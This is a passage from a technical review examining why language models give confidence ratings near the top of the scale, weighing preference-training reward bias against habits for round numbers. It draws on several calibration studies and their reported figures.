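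The bonus of 1 means that raters prefer 95 to 60 only 73 percent of the time. But training multiplies the odds of 95 against 60 by nearly 55, because the small β lets the model move far from its starting point. With β = 1, the new probabilities would be about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.46. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, so the formula gives the direction and limit of the change, not a forecast.

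### When the best number is the highest one

If the bonus keeps rising with the stated number and nothing is deducted for confident errors, the model scores best by giving the highest number on the scale, whether its answer is a wild guess or nearly certain. Reward models often do score correct answers higher, and participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with correct answers, so DeVilling goes too far in describing RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". But the reward for being right and the bonus for sounding sure can simply add together, in which case a higher number increases the total reward even when the answer is wrong. A reward that penalized confident errors would change this, as the section on retraining explains.

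*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a deliberately bad reward of this kind. The researchers listed eleven expressions of certainty, including "definitely" and "no doubt", and gave each answer a bonus equal to the share of them it contained, capped at 0.5. An answer with six of them earns the full bonus even if it is wrong.

A dislike of hedging isn't enough to produce a ceiling at 95. Suppose 80 and 95 both sound sure enough to earn the full bonus of 1, and 60 earns nothing. In the example above, the new probabilities would be about 0.57 for 80 and 0.43 for 95, so the model would still write 80 more often. The reward must also favour 95 over 80, but Zhou and colleagues found no such preference for extra certainty in their data. Their reward model even scored emphatic openings well below plain ones. This is a gap in the hypothesis, because the evidence about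 raters explains why a model would avoid low numbers better than why it would choose the very highest.

### Habits from earlier training

The new probabilities also depend on how likely the starting model was to write each number. If it wrote 60 with probability 0.30, 80 with 0.69 and 95 with 0.01, the original bonuses would raise the probability of 95 to only 0.09, and 80 would remain the most likely at 0.86.

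This could explain why a model often writes 95 but hardly ever 97. Suppose the starting model writes 95 three times in ten and 97 once in a thousand, and 97 earns a slightly larger bonus of 1.05. After training, 95 is still about 250 times as likely. The starting probabilities and the reward multiply each other, so a model that favoured 95 before preference training could still have got much of its ceiling from that training.

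A prompt can also change the starting probabilities, so it could override a ceiling that preference training had created. Suppose an instruction would make the starting model write 60 with probability 0.99 and 95 with probability 0.01. If the bonuses stay the same, the trained model would still write 60 about 64 percent of the time.

### Why easy and hard questions end up looking alike

If each number's bonus is the same on every question, training also shrinks the differences in stated confidence between questions. The next example applies the original bonuses and β to an easy question and a hard one.

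| Question | Probability of 60 | Probability of 80 | Probability of 95 | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 87.0 |
| Easy, after training | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 94.0 |
| Hard, before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 69.5 |
| Hard, after training | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 88.4 |

The difference in average confidence between the easy and hard questions falls from 17.5 points to 5.5. With greedy decoding it disappears, because the starting model writes 95 for the easy question and 60 for the hard one, while the trained model writes 95 for both. Preference training could in this way turn a model with useful ratings into one that always gives the same rating.

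The information is still present in the token probabilities, but the user can't see it in the written number. Both before and after training, the odds of 95 against 60 are 36 times higher on the easy question than on the hard one.

A reward model could prevent the flattening by rewarding high confidence only when the answer is correct. The models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging on right and wrong answers alike, which is close to the uniform bonus in the example. However, they tested verbal hedges rather than the numerical confidence ratings in which the ceiling appears.

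### From assured words to high numbers

The main weakness of the hypothesis is that preference data rarely contain numerical confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues point out that datasets for training reward models generally lack prompts that ask for confidence and answers that state it. The prompts for the reinforcement learning stage may not ask for it either. Leng and colleagues added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts for their methods, but trained their standard PPO model without them. In ordinary preference training, then, a rater may never compare an answer that states 60 percent confidence with one that states 95, and the model may rarely write either figure.

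The hypothesis holds only if the preference for an assured tone carries over to numbers. This could happen in the reward model if it scores "60 percent" the way it scores "I'm not entirely sure". Researchers can test for this by appending confidence scores to answers. It could also happen in the language model if learning to sound sure in sentences makes it write higher numbers. Both are plausible, but evidence about hedging in words doesn't establish either.

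People respond differently to numbers and verbal hedges. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants rated confident advisors above those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't dislike advisors who gave numerical probabilities or ranges of outcomes, and when choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked a "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

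Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found similar results in later studies. In all but one, people were more likely to choose an advisor's forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. All this advice was about uncertain events, where an honest advisor can't be sure. A rater might be less forgiving of a model that states 60 percent confidence on a trivia question, because the answer is known and the low confidence suggests that the model doesn't know it.

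People also object to confident errors when they find out about them. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence displays in chatbots, participants found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer damaged their trust. Raters could therefore teach a reward model to penalise confident mistakes, but only if they check the facts instead of judging by tone.

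Some preference data do take confidence scores into account. The annotation instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data, include a separate assessment of honesty and uncertainty. They class scores above 80 as high, so raters have no reason to prefer a 95 to an 85. They also label answers that are confident but entirely wrong "Confidently Incorrect". A reward model fitted to such judgements could push confidence down on questions the language model often gets wrong.

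Preference training doesn't always make a model state the same confidence for every answer. Tian and colleagues ranked trivia answers from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, a model trained with RLHF, by its stated confidence, then measured accuracy as they kept more or fewer of the top-ranked answers. Ranking by stated confidence scored 0.879, where 1 is perfect, and ranking by agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.869. If ChatGPT had written the same number every time, its stated confidence couldn't have matched the sampling method.

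## Do experiments show that preference training causes the ceiling?

Leng and colleagues ran the most direct experiments, on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They found that preference training can push stated confidence to the top of the scale. But their figures suggest that the models were already close to the top before preference training, so much of the ceiling needs another explanation.

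### Models before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues first compared two pairs of models that anyone can download. One pair was Llama 3 8B after SFT and the same model after further training with PPO. The other was Tulu 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, after SFT and then after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

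The SFT versions used more of the scale, while the versions with preference training gave mostly high ratings. Leng and colleagues found the same pattern on five other question sets. They generated the ratings by random sampling, so greedy decoding can't explain the pattern. Both models in each pair share an SFT stage, so SFT can't explain the difference either, whereas it could in most comparisons between base and chat models. But the comparison can't show which part of preference training raised the ratings.

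### Reward models and high numbers

Preference data rarely contain confidence ratings, so the hypothesis holds only if reward models favour high ratings without being trained to. Leng and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of an answer and added a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so only the rating could change the reward model's score.

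| Reward model | Better answers: high rating preferred | Worse answers: high rating preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 60% | 59% |

The first two models strongly favoured the high rating, even on the worse answers. The ratings could also outweigh answer quality. ArmoRM picked the worse answer in 8 percent of pairs without ratings, but in 59 percent when the worse answer had a high rating and the better one had a low rating.

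These tests included an instruction explaining the confidence scale. When Leng and colleagues removed it, the bias weakened but kept the same direction.

The Tulu result measures something slightly different because its implied reward depends on how much DPO changed an answer's probability. When two copies of an answer differ only in their rating, the answer's contribution cancels out, so the copy with the high rating gets more reward only if DPO raised the odds of that rating relative to the low one. DPO did so in about 60 percent of pairs and lowered the odds in the rest, which is a fairly weak effect.

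The test compares high ratings with very low ones, so it doesn't show the preference for a 10 over an 8 that would be necessary to produce a ceiling. The worse answers in RewardBench also aren't necessarily wrong, and a low rating on a clumsy but correct answer would be a mistake.

### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues then trained new models to see whether a different reward would change their stated confidence. They started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, used 20,480 prompts, and trained each model in four ways:

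- **Plain PPO** used an ordinary reward model and never asked for confidence during training.
- **PPO with confidence prompts** used the same reward model but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.
- **PPO-M** used the same confidence prompts with a corrected reward model.
- **PPO-C** used the confidence prompts and the ordinary reward model, but calculated the reward differently.

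For PPO-M, they fine-tuned the reward model with this loss on each pair of answers:

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)).

Here r(better, high) is the score for the better answer with a high confidence rating, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high ratings on better answers and to low ratings on worse ones. After this correction, the Llama reward model scored the high rating above the low one on only 38 percent of the worse answers, down from 94 percent. When answers had no ratings, it still identified the better one 82 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent before.

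PPO-C removes the rating from the text before the reward model scores it. The final reward is

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the score without the rating, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence divided by 10, and w is a weight, set to 2 in the main experiments. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 3 with a rating of 10 and only 1 with a rating of 0. An answer that scores 0 earns −1 with a rating of 10 and 1 with a rating of 0.

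PPO-C treats an above-average score as a sign that the answer deserves confidence, and PPO-M relies on which answer the preference data marked as better. Neither correction uses the correct answers. PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule, because its reward is linear in the confidence rating. The best rating is therefore always 10 or 0, and a model that expects to be right 70 percent of the time gains nothing by writing 7.

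### Results for Llama

Leng and colleagues tested every version on six question sets: school maths, science, everyday knowledge, common misconceptions, counting objects and professional exams. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. These are averages over the six sets:

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B version | Right | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
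| Direct | SFT | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 94.1% |
| Direct | Plain PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95.2% |
| Direct | PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 99.7% |
| Direct | PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 91.9% |
| Direct | PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 86.9% |
| Step by step | SFT | 58.3% | 0.348 | 0.570 | 93.0% |
| Step by step | Plain PPO | 64.4% | 0.298 | 0.579 | 94.2% |
| Step by step | PPO with confidence prompts | 63.9% | 0.348 | 0.538 | 98.7% |
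| Step by step | PPO-M | 66.1% | 0.256 | 0.573 | 91.6% |
| Step by step | PPO-C | 65.8% | 0.208 | 0.575 | 86.7% |

The last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, as in the table for Humanity's Last Exam. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident in every bin. It should be nearly exact for a model that almost always writes 10, because a 10 can't be too low. It may be a few points too high for the SFT version, which used more of the scale.

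Of these experiments, PPO with confidence prompts comes closest to a causal test of the hypothesis, because the model had many chances to write a confidence rating and the biased reward model could score it. After training, almost all the ratings were at the ceiling. On school maths and object counting with direct answers, accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and the AUROC is 0.5, as they would if the model wrote 10 every time. The SFT model's ratings were slightly informative before PPO and carried almost no information afterwards.

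PPO-M is the control. It used the same starting SFT model, prompts, algorithm and settings, but a different reward model. ECE was lower with the corrected reward model in all 24 comparisons (two models, two prompts and six question sets). The change in reward model must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation between training runs.

But besides removing a bias, the correction also rewards low ratings on worse answers. A cleaner control would hide the rating from the reward model and leave the reward otherwise unchanged. PPO-C comes close to this when w is small. Leng and colleagues also tried w = 0.5 with direct answers, and the highest possible average confidence was 94.9 percent, close to the SFT model's 94.1. It was 99.7 percent when the reward model received the ratings. The biased reward therefore seems to account for roughly the last five points.

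### How much plain PPO adds

Plain PPO is closer to ordinary preference training because the model is never asked for its confidence during training, so any change in its confidence ratings has to carry over from other behaviour.

Accuracy plus ECE rose from the SFT models to the plain PPO models in all 24 comparisons, but only by about 1 point on average. The true rise may be larger if the SFT averages were below the upper limits given in the table. The comparisons come from just two training runs, one for each model, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent results.

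Some of the rise may be justified, because plain PPO usually made the models more accurate. But better accuracy can't explain the result on school maths with direct answers, where Llama's accuracy fell from 12.2 to 11.0 percent while its highest possible average confidence rose from 98.3 to 99.4 percent. The SFT model was probably already stating about 98 percent confidence on problems it usually got wrong.

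These results only partly support Leng and colleagues' summary that plain PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC. AUROC fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons, but ECE also fell in 13, so calibration improved slightly more often than it got worse. For example, when Llama reasoned through the maths problems step by step, PPO lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. Its stated confidence was still near 100 percent, but its accuracy had moved closer to that level, rising from 54.8 to 73.9 percent.

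With the corrections, the models kept their other gains from PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Llama scored 7.34 after SFT, 8.00 after plain PPO and 8.05 after PPO-M. Preference training can therefore improve a model's answers without raising its stated confidence.

The corrections are fragile, though. When Leng and colleagues trained the reward model on the ordinary preference loss and the PPO-M loss together, Llama's highest possible average confidence rose back to 98.8 percent. Even successful corrections may only change the number the model writes most often. On questions about common misconceptions, the most probable number was 10 after plain PPO and 9 after PPO-M.

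### Results for Mistral

The biased reward had much less effect on Mistral:

| Prompt | Mistral 7B version | Right | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | SFT | 55.2% | 0.396 | 0.550 | 94.7% |
| Direct | Plain PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 0.540 | 95.8% |
| Direct | PPO with confidence prompts | 55.4% | 0.412 | 0.536 | 96.6% |
| Direct | PPO-M | 55.7% | 0.327 | 0.516 | 88.5% |
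| Direct | PPO-C | 55.1% | 0.353 | 0.539 | 90.5% |
| Step by step | SFT | 61.8% | 0.342 | 0.570 | 96.1% |
| Step by step | Plain PPO | 63.4% | 0.337 | 0.557 | 97.0% |
| Step by step | PPO with confidence prompts | 63.8% | 0.333 | 0.554 | 97.1% |
| Step by step | PPO-M | 63.5% | 0.272 | 0.602 | 90.6% |
| Step by step | PPO-C | 64.3% | 0.296 | 0.596 | 93.8% |

The training settings may explain why. Leng and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at 0.05 for Mistral and 0.01 for Llama, and Mistral's learning rate was a fifth of Llama's. A larger penalty keeps the trained model closer to its starting probabilities, as the formula for the best trade-off implies. Mistral also had a different reward model, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

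PPO-M lowered Mistral's ECE with both prompts. Its AUROC rose with step-by-step reasoning but fell from 0.536 to 0.516 with direct answers.

### DPO can lower stated confidence

The results for DPO depend heavily on the training data. Leng and colleagues compared an SFT version of Llama 3 8B with its DPO successor, again using downloadable models. With direct answers, the highest possible average confidence rose from 95.0 to 98.4 percent. For Mistral, it rose only from 94.7 to 95.2 percent.

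Each DPO model then received more DPO training on the pairs collected for correcting reward models, using only the labels for which answer was better. This is ordinary preference training, but in Mistral the highest possible average confidence fell from 95.2 to 88.9 percent, with declines on all six question sets under both prompts. On school maths with direct answers, Mistral's accuracy barely changed, from 8.9 to 8.3 percent, but its ECE fell from 0.870 to 0.806. Llama's stated confidence also fell, but by less than a point.

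This result is evidence against the claim that preference training always raises stated confidence. The new data may have had a different effect because the researchers selected many of the pairs for a large difference in quality, but they didn't test that explanation.

They also added the two PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and called the method CDPO. In Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, it reduced average ECE from 0.329 to 0.184 and raised AUROC from 0.564 to 0.657. Preference training can therefore make stated confidence more informative if the preferences cover the confidence ratings themselves.

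### Older evidence from token probabilities

The idea that RLHF damages calibration is older than these experiments and came largely from work on token probabilities. Tian and colleagues trace it to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). Kadavath and colleagues, like several other groups, found that base models' probabilities were very well calibrated after a simple rescaling. They also looked briefly at models trained with RLHF, whose probabilities appeared less reliable.

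Tian and colleagues found a similar change in Llama 2 70B, where the token probabilities of the version with RLHF were generally less well calibrated. But their main finding was that stated confidence could be better calibrated than sampled answer probabilities, and not only in GPT-4. The table gives both calibration errors for five models trained with RLHF, with stated confidence first:

| Model | Trivia | Science | Common misconceptions |
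|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 / 0.140 | 0.234 / 0.256 | 0.389 / 0.451 |
| GPT-4 | 0.024 / 0.078 | 0.201 / 0.219 | 0.350 / 0.445 |
| Claude 1 | 0.049 / 0.074 | 0.265 / 0.216 | 0.440 / 0.432 |
| Claude 2 | 0.072 / 0.089 | 0.204 / 0.181 | 0.345 / 0.409 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.071 / 0.151 | 0.196 / 0.266 | 0.386 / 0.405 |

Stated confidence had a lower error than token probabilities in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and prompts that asked for several possible answers often widened the gap. Therefore, if token probabilities become worse calibrated after RLHF, that is poor evidence that stated confidence does too.

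The study can't show whether RLHF raised or lowered stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues didn't collect ratings from the same models before RLHF. In Llama 2 70B Chat, stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia than the sampled probabilities, but it was worse at ranking the answers from most to least reliable.

### How the measuring method changes the result

The comparison between stated confidence and token probability also depends on how researchers measure token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

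The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced the answer. Token probability was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and too high in all 20 with the full prompt. In 8 combinations, switching between the two changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. A finding that training made a model's token probabilities overconfident could therefore depend on the prompt, especially if the model was given different prompts before and after training.

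This problem affects multiple-choice questions less. When the models chose a lettered option, changing the prompt had little effect on calibration in four of the five models.

Kim and Kang also tested how stated confidence depends on the answer itself by supplying an answer and having the model write only the probability that it was correct. On average, correct answers received only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same question. Both answers received the same rating in 46 percent of pairs, and the wrong answer was rated higher in 22 percent. Confidence was low for obvious mistakes, averaging 18.3 percent when the supplied answer belonged to a different question.

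However, the average AUROC was 0.702 when the models rated their own answers across a whole question set. These results are consistent if stated confidence depends more on the question than on which plausible answer the model gives. A model could be less confident about an obscure lake than about a capital city, but give nearly the same rating to two different names for the lake.

### What remains confounded

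These experiments support the claim that preference training raises confidence ratings in some open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect is strong when the training prompts ask for ratings and a biased reward model scores them, but small when the prompts never ask for ratings. The experiments don't establish that preference training created most of the ceiling, because the SFT models were already giving very high ratings before it.

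Those ratings could come from the base models or from SFT, and testing this requires confidence ratings from base models. Neither Cacioli nor Müller and colleagues could get usable ones. Kim and Kang could use only some of the responses from the base versions of three models: 12 percent for Ministral 3 8B, 16 percent for Llama 3 8B and 37 percent for Mistral 7B. The questions on which a base model follows the format may not be typical, so an average over them could be misleading.

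Two base models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave far more usable responses (93 and 97 percent), enough for a direct comparison. But their software comes with a chat format, and their training data may already have included conversations or instructions. If so, they don't reliably show how a model behaves before instruction training.

The SFT stage has a similar problem because its example answers sometimes come from other chat models, which may have gone through preference training. An SFT model could therefore learn a ceiling that preference training created in another model. It could also learn one from human writing. Some models trained without preference data give nearly constant high ratings too, as a later section describes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run SFT on examples of known origin and collect confidence ratings before and after each training stage.

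## Is the ceiling a habit of choosing certain numbers?

The SFT models in Leng and colleagues' experiments already gave very high confidence ratings before preference training, so those ratings must have an earlier source. One possible source is the training text, where "95%" and "100%" are far more common than "83%". A model might therefore produce them out of habit whenever a prompt asks for a percentage. If so, human raters would have little to do with the ceiling.

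### Three numbers cover most answers

Dai (2026), in *Rescaling Confidence*, tested this idea on six models. The models answered 1,000 four-choice exam questions (MMLU), 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Dai prompted them to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers | Share of the three commonest ratings | Different ratings used | AUROC |
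|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

Multiples of five made up 89 to 97 percent of the ratings, although only 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of five. The two Llama models wrote 90 most often, which is just below the 95 to 100 percent ceiling. The study therefore shows a preference for round numbers in all six models, but not necessarily a ceiling in all six.

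The preference for round numbers is present in the token probabilities and isn't caused by greedy decoding. When Dai repeated the exam questions with random sampling, GPT-5.2 still wrote a multiple of five 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent under greedy decoding.

A model can give useful ratings with very few numbers, as model B in the first section did with only 40 and 95. It loses almost no information by writing 95 instead of 94, but it loses a lot by writing 95 when 60 would be right. The AUROCs in Dai's study are well above those that Cacioli found in small models.

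### Finer and coarser scales

Dai then changed the scale and used meta-d′ to measure the effect on how well the model's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the level of skill at the task that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to separate them equally well. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, the model's actual skill, gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the ratings use all the available information and 0 if they carry none.

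| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

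Every model had its highest M-ratio on the scale from 0 to 20. Scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 50 gave intermediate results, and accuracy changed by less than one point between scales.

The scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, one for each multiple of five between 0 and 100, so a rating of 19 means the same as 95. If a model already kept to multiples of five and treated numbers only as labels, the new scale would make no difference. But the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings on the exam questions, a measure of their spread, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from about three equally common numbers to about seven. This fits the idea of a number habit, because 95 is a familiar figure and 19 is not.

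The change had little effect on overconfidence, though. ECE fell by only 2 to 4 points, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Qwen3-30B. If the numbers 95 and 100 were the main cause of overconfidence, replacing them should have lowered ECE much more.

The gain in M-ratio may also be smaller than it looks. For Llama 4 Scout, M-ratio rose by 9 percent, but meta-d′ rose by only 2 percent, from 1.52 to 1.55. The two should rise by the same percentage if accuracy, and with it d′, stays the same.

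Other researchers have found that different scales work best when models grade text. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with human graders on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) got the best average results from GPT-4 with a scale from 1 to 10. The 0 to 20 scale may therefore be better only for confidence ratings, or only with Dai's prompt.

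### Raising the bottom of the scale

In another test, Dai kept 100 as the top of the scale, raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60, and told the models that the lowest number meant no confidence at all. Raising the bottom to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 sharply lowered the M-ratio in every model.

On a scale from 60 to 100, 80 means 50 percent confidence and 98 means 95 percent. A model that applied this scale correctly would adjust its ratings to fit it. If the model were only repeating the numbers it usually chooses, it would still write 95, which means only 87.5 percent on this scale.

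GPT-5.2 neither repeated the same numbers on the new scale nor rescaled them correctly. On the ordinary scale, the central 90 percent of its ratings spanned 12.4 points. Repeating the numbers would have kept that span, and rescaling them correctly would have reduced it to 5 points. The actual span was 2.9 points, or 7.2 percent of the new range, because the ratings crowded closer to the top. Dai concludes that models treat numbers as tokens rather than as positions on a scale. The crowding shows that the models failed to use the new range properly, but a habit of repeating the same numbers can't explain it.

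Part of the fall in M-ratio could come from the way Dai calculated it. To calculate meta-d′, Dai had to divide the ratings into high and low, and tried cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.95 of the way up the scale. With the 0.9 cut-off, a 95 counts as high on the ordinary scale but low on the scale from 60 to 100. The M-ratio can therefore change even if the model writes the same numbers.

### Ranges with odd endpoints

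Dai also used scales that don't end in a round number. On the scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 71 to 83 percent of the ratings. The scales from 7 to 79 and 14 to 86 gave similar results. On the scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58 to 68 percent of the ratings, although they are only 7 of the 36 available numbers.

Some ratings were outside the range. Dai counted those that missed it by more than 5 percent of its width, which on the scale from 3 to 38 means ratings of 40 or more, or of 1 or less. This violation rate was 8.6 percent of responses for GPT-5.2 and 21.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. The rate doesn't separate a 95, which would be clear evidence of a number habit, from a 40, which could be a rounded 38.

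Ending the ordinary scale at 97 instead of 100 lowered every model's M-ratio by about 0.02. Dai takes this as a sign that 100 is an especially strong anchor, though the drop is very small.

These tests are good evidence that models prefer round numbers even when the scale gives them no reason to. They are weaker evidence about why the ratings are high, since 35 and 70 are as round as 95.

### Problems with the data

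Dai reports that GPT-5.2 scored 78 percent on GSM8K and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75 percent. These scores look far too low for such models, given that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Leng and colleagues trained with PPO scored 73.9 percent on school maths when it reasoned step by step.

Dai doesn't explain the low scores. The prompt told the models to solve the problems step by step, though Dai says in the limitations that the study used no such prompting. Dai excluded replies in the wrong format, so they shouldn't have lowered the scores either. The software may have marked some correct answers as wrong, but nothing in the paper confirms this. If this happened, the ECE, AUROC and M-ratio would be unreliable, but the ratings would be unaffected because they don't depend on the marking.

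Other figures conflict with each other:

- **Accuracy.** GPT-5.2 has an overall accuracy of 81 percent, but its results on the three question sets average 79 percent.
- **Entropy.** Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4 percent of cases, two other numbers in 23.7 percent and everything else in 7.9 percent. Those shares imply an entropy of at least 1.15 bits, but Dai gives 0.95. The entropies of both Qwen models are also too low.
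- **Average confidence.** Qwen3-30B wrote 100 most often, and the central 90 percent of its ratings spanned 7.8 points. About 95 percent of its ratings must then have been 92 or higher, which puts the average at 87 or more. But accuracy plus ECE, which the average can't exceed, comes to only 85 percent.

Some of these conflicts involve the ratings, so the exact percentages need checking against the raw data. But this study is not the only evidence for the general finding that models tend to give round numbers.

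### Round numbers in other tasks

Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade summaries of news articles from 1 to 100 and collected 64,000 grades. Most were between 70 and 100, with 90 and 95 especially common, and the models almost never used the numbers from 1 to 60. The same high round numbers appear even when a model isn't rating its own confidence. Stureborg and colleagues point out that schools and universities also rarely give grades below 60, so the models may have learned the pattern from human grades.

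But the favourite number isn't always near the top of the scale. When a model graded 1,000 student essays out of 100 in *CBEval* (2024), the grades also clustered on multiples of five, but the most common was 65. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found model graders avoiding both ends of the scale. A general preference for 95 and 100 can't explain all of these results, so the favourite number must depend at least partly on the task.

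Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found a way to measure number habits directly. They asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random number within a grading scale. A model without number habits would give each number the same probability, so any departure from equal probabilities shows which numbers it favours. They then corrected the model's grades by changing its raw score l(y) for each number y to

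l(y) + λ · [log U(y) − log P_random(y)],

where U(y) is the equal probability, P_random(y) is the probability the model gave y when asked for a random number, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Numbers that the model favours for no reason lose some of their score.

The correction worked best when the random-number prompt also included the grading instructions. When the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's grades and human grades rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For Qwen2.5 14B, it rose only from 0.816 to 0.821. On a test of chatbot answers, the average correlation over the five models hardly changed. A habit of choosing certain numbers can therefore badly distort one model's ratings while hardly affecting another's. The study's scales ended at 4 or 5, so its results don't show how strongly models favour 95.

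### Percentages in training text

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) examined how often different percentages appear in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. In the first million samples, 50, 95 and 100 percent were far more common than nearby percentages, and there were smaller peaks at other multiples of five and ten. The round numbers in models' confidence ratings match this pattern well.

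Many of these percentages don't express confidence in an answer. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto suggest that some of the 95s come from "95% confidence interval", a standard term in statistics. "100%" often appears in phrases such as "100% organic" and in computer code that sets the width of a web page.

They also read 100 uses of "100%" from questions and answers, after removing code and similar cases. In 44 of them the phrase was negated, as in "not always 100% reliable". Half of these 44 expressed uncertainty, for example "I'm not 100% sure". Writers used only 3 of the 100 to say they were completely certain. So "100%" is common in text, but people rarely use it to say they are certain.

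Verbal expressions of confidence show a similar pattern. In the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. The rates for "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were 222 in questions and 436 in answers. A model that copied how people answer questions on these sites would hedge fairly often.

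An experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggests that the model hadn't learned to associate "100%" with correct answers either. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's" to trivia questions and let the model complete the answer. They tried seven phrasings on each of four question sets. In 21 of the 28 combinations, the model gave the correct answer a lower probability after a phrase with 100 percent than after the same phrase with 90 percent.

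How often people write "95%" when asked how sure they are matters more for explaining the ceiling than how often they write it overall. A model trained on text takes context into account, so it could learn to write 50 in a sentence about coin flips and 95 after a request for confidence. The number habit could therefore explain the ceiling, but only if people usually give such high numbers when asked for their confidence, which the counts from the Pile don't measure.

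### Why the high numbers win

The models Dai tested most often gave ratings of 90, 95 and 100. If the rating depended only on how often a number appears in text, they would often write 50, which is one of the most common percentages in the Pile. Accuracy partly explains the difference, because these models got roughly 70 to 80 percent of the questions right, so numbers well above 50 were often appropriate. But it doesn't explain why they wrote 95 or 100 so much more often than 70 or 80.

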